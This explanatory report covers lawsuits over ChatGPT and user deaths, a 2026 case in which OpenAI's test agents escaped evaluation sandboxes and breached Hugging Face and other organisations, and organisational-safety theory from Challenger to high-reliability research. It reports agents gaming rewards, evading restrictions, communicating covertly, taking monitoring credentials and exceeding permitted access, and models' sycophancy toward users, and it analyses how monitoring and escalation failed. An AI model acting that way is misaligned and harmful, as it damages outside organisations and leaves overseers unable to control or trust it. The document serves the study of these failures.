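In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a related lawsuit to continue. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, claims in the suit that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI wanted the suit dismissed because the mother's estate had already sued in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge found the two suits different enough for both to proceed, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was at fault.

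OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Raine broke its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about suicide, and that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. The company also argues that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but it could still have made matters worse.

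The claim that nobody could have foreseen such use looks weaker. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that, a year earlier, people had used ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice. But in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, tested how its technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

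In suits over mass shootings, OpenAI has made two broader arguments that could also affect the claims about users' deaths. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that in November the company called ChatGPT an online service, not a product, and claimed that the constitutional right to free speech protects its conversations. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* relies partly on product liability, and that part would be harder to win if a court agreed that ChatGPT is not a product. Bloomberg Government notes that the judge in a similar suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, rejected the free-speech argument and let most of the family's claims proceed.

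State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight other states on 14 October, and Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports a further suit on 17 November. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people are "industry-leading" and that no system can be perfect (quoted in Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's suit includes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

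## AI safety evaluations that harmed outside organisations in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and AI companies test their agents' hacking ability to decide what safeguards to use. The best-documented case occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen agents evade their restrictions in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know this, and the tests resumed.

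Most of the evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report, both published on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also investigated. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The early warnings all came before that week, so the account of how staff handled them comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee its review.

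### Who knew what at OpenAI

| Date | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel to communicate, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The tests continued |
| 27 June | On-call staff received an alert and traced it to the same channel | Decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Security staff opened an incident, a day after agents had overloaded an internal service | Repaired the service and let evaluations resume |
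| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | Disclosed the attack, which it had reported to the police |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew only what Hugging Face had published | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI's investigators to its own agents | Began stopping the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach of Hugging Face's systems on 21 July. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

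Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the June decision, based on OpenAI's technical report. The decision is easier to understand given that staff who test hacking ability expect to see hacking and probably receive many alerts that need no action. They needed a reason to treat this alert differently, and the team that had seen agents online in May could have given them one.

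A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that information might have been worth. Suppose one alert in 20 means that agents have really escaped, so the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that a sighting like the one in May is ten times as likely when the test environment is faulty as when it is sound. Someone who knows about both faces odds of 10 to 19:

10 ÷ (10 + 19) ≈ 34%

A responder might reasonably let a test continue at 5%, but hardly at 34%.

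The 5 July incident was a better opportunity, because security staff were already examining the service the agents had misused. OpenAI writes that the channel's existence and significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible". On-call staff had traced the June alert to that channel only eight days earlier, so their finding apparently did not reach the leaders. The repair happened to erase the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

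OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before using it, but the agents found flaws in it that nobody had known about. It would be unfair to expect a company to list such flaws in advance, but by late May OpenAI's staff had watched an escape, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face reached its height. As with the flattering ChatGPT update, some employees noticed a problem before the harm occurred, and the organisation made too little use of what they knew.

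### Responsibility between companies and contractors

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ran tests that harmed outsiders. Axios reports that both companies acknowledged, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April.

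An evaluation is misconfigured when its settings permit something its designers wanted to forbid. If one company does everything, it is clearly responsible for the settings. But developers also give their models to outside specialists, which divides the relevant knowledge. The contractor knows how it built the test environment, while the developer knows what its newest model can do and which safeguards it has switched off. Each can reasonably believe that the other has checked whether the environment can contain the model.

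Some of the incidents involved outside evaluators. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. This wording does not establish who was at fault in those incidents.

The Hugging Face attack shows how quickly responsibility can spread to several organisations. OpenAI's agents also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. The customer was running a security test related to OpenAI's, and according to Dubach, its version had an access point that the standard version lacks. Modal said its platform had not been breached. The customer may have been careless and Modal may be right, but neither had agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Any mistakes they made could affect how the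 parties divide the cost, but would not give OpenAI permission to enter the application.

There is a stronger case for leaving the final check on an outsourced test with the developer than for making the contractor answer for the test. The developer can compare reports from all its contractors and its own staff, while a contractor sees only one test. Similarly, only AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25, could compare complaints about the machine from several hospitals. The developer can also withhold the model until someone has confirmed in writing who will monitor the test, who may stop it and who will tell an outside organisation if the agents reach it. The case for making the contractor answer is that it chose the settings, and that a developer that had to supervise every detail might stop using outside evaluators, whose independence is valuable. Even if the developer kept the final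 check, the contractor would still have to describe the test environment to it accurately.

### Telling the organisations affected

OpenAI took about a week after the worst of the attack to discover that its agents were responsible, and then told Hugging Face promptly. Until then, Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

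The Australian government may have waited longer for a warning. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said in October that the company had notified the affected organisations, but it doesn't give the dates of those notices. If OpenAI discovered the access only in the investigation it began on 19 July, the Australian agencies went at least 19 days without a warning. An organisation that hasn't been warned cannot respond by changing its passwords or checking what it has lost, however responsibly the developer behaves afterwards.

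Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time he sued. The higher figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, so some may have affected nobody outside OpenAI. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

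European law might not have required a report either. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says that an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The rule treats release as the point when a model becomes dangerous to outsiders, but here the danger arose during testing, partly because OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' versions have.

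### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

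OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This monitoring already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, can use tools.

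The company also moved staff to security and safety work. One source estimated that about a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems moved to security infrastructure in August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, a Romanian article based on Reuters reporting. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that in September OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six.

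An incident on 20 September was an early test of the new arrangements. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. That is four times the 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts, although OpenAI may not have classed this alert as one of them. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI had improved its monitoring more than its response to alerts.

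OpenAI has since introduced a central system called Control Room, which it says can stop any model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that monitors can order a stop themselves, and that every task involving an agent now needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough. The monitors' authority matters more than the 35 seconds. In September the two hours passed before anyone decided to stop the run, so a faster switch that still relied on a person's decision would have saved almost no time. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside evaluators into its labs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

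### David Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He had helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks and, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, had overseen safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He does not think better formal safety procedures will be enough.

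Robinson criticises iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He argues that this makes failures inevitable, and that they will become more serious as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Financial Express reports that he also called for new science on controlling systems that act by themselves. He considered the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry", given how fast and flexibly people work there.

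An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company keeps its models within what it can manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face attack and again after the September incident, and says the first pause was costly. But both pauses followed an incident, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising.

His comparison with other industries has limits. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes that nuclear engineers and airlines also learned by trial and error, developing their methods after disasters. Aviation already had certification, simulators and a specialist regulator when Boeing let a single sensor control MCAS. Extra layers of safeguards also help less when they fail for the same reason. OpenAI had three chances to recognise the problem between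 May and July, and a shared record of warnings might have helped more than a fourth group of responders who didn't know about the earlier warnings.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions), made a complaint similar to Robinson's when he resigned in May 2024, accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He gave this warning two years before the attack, so it was not hindsight, but it was too general to identify which test to stop. The Reuters sources were more specific, saying that staff had told executives and the board about weak security, and that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a thorough security check. They spoke anonymously, and much of their concern was about people stealing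 secrets. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks its internal tools and keeps its most sensitive projects on separate systems.

### Training or organisation

OpenAI accepts that poor escalation contributed to the attack, but gives much more space to how its models behaved. It identifies four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Its evidence for the first two is good. Cheating of a complex kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and the training sometimes rewarded it. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

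(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

Bad management alone would not easily explain that pattern. Some agents also refused to join the attack, so the same rules and supervision did not always produce the same behaviour.

But people had chosen the conditions in which the models behaved this way. They set tasks that might have no solution, gave some agents far more reasoning capacity than customers get, and switched off protections. OpenAI later found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. The company had a legitimate reason to remove these, since it wanted to know what the models could do at their most capable, but testing them this way made close supervision more necessary.

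The two explanations answer different parts of a simple product:

risk of harm = chance that agents try to break out × chance that nobody stops them in time

Better training lowers the first factor, and better escalation lowers the second. The factors are not fully independent, because a badly behaved model can also attack the safeguards. For example, Axios reports that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

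OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since studied the attack. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June the on-call staff received one and let the evaluation continue. Organisational causes therefore explain the harm to outsiders better than training does, although training better explains why the agents attempted the attack.

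It is harder to show that a culture of speed caused the failures to escalate. Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth first. OpenAI replies, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that he has singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support that reply and weaken any claim that OpenAI's culture is uniquely bad, but they don't weaken Robinson's claim about the whole industry.

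Information also gets lost between teams in careful organisations that are under no unusual pressure. The most useful evidence would be the records of the 5 July incident, which could show who approved the restart, what they had read and whether a deadline influenced them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs.

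## What the cases share and how theories explain them

In six of the eight cases below, people inside the responsible organisation saw a sign of the danger before at least some of the harm occurred. The last column sorts the cases by the three ways of missing a harm: untested, tested under a wrong assumption, or noticed but not acted on.

| Case | What people tested | What they left out | Who knew beforehand | How they missed the harm |
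|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Hardware failures, on paper | Software errors and fast typing | The manufacturer, which had reports of injuries | Untested; not acted on |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots' response to a moving stabiliser | The other alarms a faulty sensor sets off | Employees who asked about the single sensor | Wrong assumption; not acted on |
| Uber test car | Driving software | Whether a lone operator watched the road | Managers, who had caught 18 operators using phones | Wrong assumption; not acted on |
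| Eye screening in Thailand | Accuracy on photographs | Poor light, slow connections and long journeys | Nurses, engineers and officials, each in part | Untested; wrong assumption |
| US health-cost algorithm | Accuracy of cost predictions | Whether equally ill patients got equal scores | Apparently nobody | Untested |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Posts that its software and few reviewers could read | Most hate speech in Burmese | Staff at headquarters, whom an outsider warned in 2015 | Not acted on |
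| ChatGPT update | Stored questions, misuse and user ratings | Flattery | Some expert testers | Untested; not acted on |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents' hacking ability in an isolated environment | Flaws that let the agents out | An internal team and on-call staff | Wrong assumption; not acted on |

In six of the eight cases, a better test might have helped, but somebody already had information that could have changed the decision. The two medical algorithms are the exceptions. This proportion can't be generalised, because cases become well known when somebody investigates them, and investigators look for warnings. Still, the pattern raises the question of why competent people carry on after a warning, which sociologists and engineers have argued about for decades.

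### The Challenger launch and the normalisation of deviance

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice that night. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The engineers worried about the O-rings, rubber rings that sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. Hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. Cold makes rubber stiff, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing a cold joint to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The coldest O-rings on any earlier launch had been at 53°F, but the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F.

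The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the telephone conference from testimony. Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. A NASA manager said he was "appalled", and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers for their view.

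Normally, a contractor had to show NASA that its rocket was ready to fly. Lund testified that his team tried that evening to prove instead that it would fail, and could not. Boisjoly had no figures for the effect of cold, and somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Comparing all the earlier flights would have helped him, because all four launches with joints colder than 65°F had shown O-ring damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. But the discussion centred on flights with damage, which hid most of this pattern.

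The commission blamed poor communication. NASA had restricted launches in July 1985 because of the O-rings, and Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The officials with final authority did not know about the waivers or the engineers' objection. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known everything.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA had come to accept O-ring damage over several years, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The shuttle's design allowed for no O-ring erosion, so the first instance violated it. Engineers analysed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate that much, and let the next shuttle fly. Their decision became a precedent, and they judged later damage against earlier damage instead of against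 the design. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they also tried repairs such as adding heat-resistant putty, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

Boisjoly's testimony is some of the best evidence for her account. Six months before the launch, he had warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order", according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. Yet he told the commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions, meaning conditions like those of earlier flights. The engineer who argued hardest against this launch had therefore accepted damage that the design did not allow.

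Vaughan thought that the people at NASA and Thiokol sincerely believed the launch was safe, partly because each saw only some of the evidence. She called this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's division of labour keeps information from people without anyone trying to hide it. Barkett and colleagues contrast her account with the "amoral calculator" explanation of disasters, in which managers knowingly choose money over lives.

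Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected in an appendix to its report that NASA had treated earlier successes as evidence of safety. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned before Challenger. If one launch in 25 ended in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be:

0.96²⁴ ≈ 38%

Such a record is therefore quite likely even when the risk is far higher than anyone would accept for a crew.

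### Whether naming the problem cured it

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the two disasters in detail.

The design did not allow for foam loss either. But foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the incident a lower status than similar ones had received, and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of its wing, and again they had to prove that the shuttle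 was unsafe. Managers cancelled one request and asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for another, which they could hardly do without the pictures.

The Columbia accident also helps to decide between Vaughan's explanation and the earlier commission's. If poor communication had been the whole problem at NASA, wider knowledge of the foam strike should have changed the outcome. News of the strike spread through the agency the day after launch, and managers still did not consider it a danger. This supports Vaughan, but communication also mattered. The engineers described their damage analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but a manager left out those doubts when summarising the analysis aloud for the senior team.

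NASA had reorganised its safety work after Challenger. Under pressure to save money, later managers moved more work to contractors and cut safety staff, and the board found one person holding three safety posts. It also concluded that the reforms had made people more confident, because everyone knew NASA had made many changes. The board's finding is less independent of Vaughan than it looks, because she wrote most of the chapter that compares the accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume.

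Columbia shows that an investigation and a reorganisation did not fix the problem for long. It is weaker evidence about whether understanding normalisation helps, because Vaughan published her book ten years after NASA began its reforms and there is little sign that the agency used her analysis before 2003.

Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board afterwards had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. NASA then flew 22 more missions through 2011 without losing a crew. Two losses in the first 113 flights suggest a risk of about 1.8% per flight, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights is about 68%, so the safe flights are weak evidence about the reforms. NASA's reaction to the next anomaly is more informative. When a large piece of foam came off during the first mission after Columbia, in July 2005, the agency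 stopped flying for almost a year.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued that even well-run organisations will have some disasters if their technology has two properties. One is complex interactions, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each event follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, because people have time to correct a mistake in one department. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. By "normal" Perrow meant that accidents are built into such a system, not that they are frequent.

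His main example was Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments gave contradictory readings. The operators therefore believed the reactor had too much water, and they cut the flow. Each fault was small, but the operators' training had not prepared them for the combination.

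Perrow distrusted the usual remedy of adding safeguards, because a safeguard is also a part that can interact with others. Suppose a plant has one dangerous surge of pressure a year, and its valve fails to contain one surge in 100. That gives 0.01 accidents a year. A second, independent valve would reduce the figure to 0.0001. But if faults in the second valve themselves cause an accident every 50 years, the total becomes:

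0.0001 + 0.02 = 0.0201

The plant now has twice as many accidents as before. A more reliable second valve would have made it much safer, so the argument depends on how often safeguards themselves cause trouble. Perrow believed that no organisation could make nuclear power or nuclear weapons safe enough, and that society should abandon both.

### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which all seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. On a carrier, a mostly young crew lands jets on a moving deck, often within a minute of each other, and many of the crew leave every year. Yet serious accidents are rare.

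The Berkeley group attributed this to how people worked. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In a crisis, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. People trained constantly, had overlapping duties and checked each other's work. They also treated small errors as information about the whole operation, whereas NASA had treated eroded O-rings as evidence that the joint could tolerate erosion.

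Perrow and the Berkeley group agreed that complexity causes accidents, but disagreed about whether extra controls reduce the risk. Kroll and colleagues adopt Leveson's middle position. She argues that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. She considers removing a hazard from the design better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity. The Therac-20's protective circuits were worth their complexity because they made an otherwise deadly software error harmless.

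### Sagan's attempt to test the theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to find out which school was right by examining how the US military had handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, since the weapons had never exploded by accident or started a war, and the people in charge had every reason to be careful. If the Berkeley group was right, the records should show few serious near misses and provide good evidence of learning.

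Sagan found many near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong bell ring, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them from taking off.

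Here the alarm created the danger, as Perrow would have predicted. Sagan also found that commanders had hidden or explained away embarrassing incidents, so the organisations learned less than they could have. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

The test did not settle the argument, because both schools can claim the same event. The alarm that nearly launched armed aircraft fits Perrow's theory, but a quick-thinking officer prevented the launch, which is how a highly reliable organisation is supposed to work. In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), La Porte replied that Sagan had turned careful descriptions of a few organisations into a theory that the researchers who wrote them did not hold. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can say that a dangerous system without a disaster has not been running long enough. Sagan's most useful contribution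 was probably his method of studying near misses, which are much more common than disasters, so researchers do not have to wait for one.

### Cases that the theories fit badly

Normalisation of deviance requires a known anomaly that people repeatedly accept. Uber fits fairly well, since the company kept catching operators with phones but continued to rely on its operators. So does the Therac-25, whose operators became used to overriding malfunctions. The US health-cost algorithm doesn't fit, because it produced no visible anomaly. The 737 MAX before its first crash is also a poor fit, because Boeing's main mistake was an untested assumption about pilots, not a fault that had recurred in service. The ChatGPT update lasted only a few days, which left little time for repeated acceptance, although the previous version was already too flattering.

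Perrow's theory works best for events that take seconds, such as the Therac-25's clash between two software routines or the MAX's combination of alarms. It explains little about Facebook in Myanmar, where the danger grew for years and the main cause was a shortage of people who could read Burmese. The OpenAI agents interacted in ways nobody had expected, but staff had weeks to stop them. Even Challenger fits badly, and Perrow did not count it as a normal accident because NASA and Thiokol knew about the faulty part.

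The research on high reliability has a different gap, which concerns harm to outsiders. A sailor who makes a mistake on a carrier deck may kill a colleague within seconds, so everyone can see the error and has a strong reason to prevent another. The patients whom the health-cost algorithm passed over never knew it, and the company that sold the software suffered no immediate loss. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar limit in the technology industry. Large internet companies keep very complex services running by agreeing beforehand how much failure they will tolerate before they delay new features. Because downtime costs these companies money, this practice is weaker evidence that they would do the same to prevent harm to outsiders.

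### Kroll and colleagues' six unlearned lessons

Two articles published in 2026 apply this research to AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from industrial and financial disasters. The title refers to AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, and to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about a car industry that blamed crashes on drivers and roads.

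| Lesson | Disasters they cite | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations perceive risk poorly | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth and profit | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies release products in rapid cycles, and people come to depend on test versions |
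| Managers do not want bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl, cybersecurity failures | Companies rely on filters in place of wider oversight |
| Designers pass responsibility to operators and users | Uber, Air France flight 447, Chernobyl | Companies put a "human in the loop" and disclaim later harm |

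The third lesson is that a deadline can make a safety test dangerous. Operators at Chernobyl had planned a test for the daytime but postponed it for many hours so the plant could keep supplying factories that had quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test without recognising that the reactor was in a hazardous state.

Kroll and colleagues' other example of rush is less convincing. The US Navy had cut short the *Scorpion*'s overhaul before it sank in 1968, but investigators never established why it sank. The six lessons also overlap. Chernobyl appears under three of them, and the 737 MAX could have appeared under at least three. The overlap makes the lessons weaker as an explanation, since almost any disaster would match at least one, but they can still serve as a checklist, which is useful if it prompts somebody to ask the right question.

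### Barkett and colleagues' four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues use a narrower theory. They take four mechanisms from Vaughan and later writers, and illustrate them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who want to wait have to prove that waiting is necessary.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
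- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Erosion of independent oversight occurs when a regulator becomes a partner of the industry it regulates.

They see all four mechanisms in AI companies, which compete to release models, cite benchmark results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate safety teams from product teams, and write and enforce most of their own safety rules. They consider the danger greater than at NASA or Boeing because AI companies are young and their systems are harder to inspect. They also write that each of the older disasters involved only one mechanism, while AI combines them. But they explain Challenger by both production pressure and false assurance, which contradicts their claim about the older disasters.

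The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of structural secrecy than of false assurance, the topic under which Barkett and colleagues cite it. OpenAI's leaders let the tests resume in July without knowing what an internal team had seen in May, and nothing published suggests that a record of safe tests had persuaded them to do so.

A more basic difficulty is that deviance requires a norm. NASA's engineers could compare an eroded O-ring with a specification that allowed no erosion. AI has few settled standards, and Barkett and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is an anomaly. They think this makes the problem worse, because practices that a mature industry would reject can become the standard from the start. That may be true, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because measuring drift requires a standard to measure it against.

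### Hindsight

After an accident, it is easy to see which warning mattered. Feynman compared flying with eroded O-rings to Russian roulette. The Columbia board replied that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal. NASA's engineers expected many anomalies on every flight, examined them one at a time, and often saw several clean launches after a bad one. In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, anomalies were so normal that another one did not look like a signal of danger.

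Barkett and colleagues accept the objection. They write that the full evidence for their theory exists only after the disaster it predicts, and that they cannot prove that AI companies are drifting towards one. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but Barkett and colleagues concede that both would also happen in organisations that were learning under difficult conditions.

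They propose distinguishing learning from the normalisation of danger by looking at what precedes a policy change. A company that is learning should change its policies after new safety findings, while one that is normalising danger should loosen them after a competitor's release. This is a good test in principle because its results could contradict the theory. In practice, the two kinds of event may be hard to separate, since a competitor's new model often brings new safety findings.

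### Studying only failures

A second objection concerns organisations that faced the same pressures and had no disaster. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and that nine of those ten were under heavy production pressure. Pressure then looks like the cause. Whether it is depends on the other 990:

| Safe organisations under pressure | Disasters among all organisations under pressure | Disasters among the rest |
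|---|---|---|
| 198 of 990 (20%) | 9 of 207 (4.3%) | 1 of 793 (0.1%) |
| 891 of 990 (90%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

Pressure multiplies the risk by more than 30 in the first row and makes no difference in the second. Someone who studied only the ten disasters could not tell which row was true. NASA and Thiokol made a similar mistake by looking mainly at flights with damaged O-rings.

Barkett and colleagues state that their cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, whereas organisations that have had no disaster rarely open their files. They also cite a 2023 review of 33 studies, which found normalisation of deviance in all five industries it covered, from oil to health care. The review shows that the process is common, but not that it is dangerous. If nearly every organisation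 normalises some deviance, the process alone cannot explain why so few have disasters.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a period without accidents does not prove a system was safe, even though an accident proves it was unsafe. Research on high reliability has the opposite bias, because the Berkeley group mostly studied successes.

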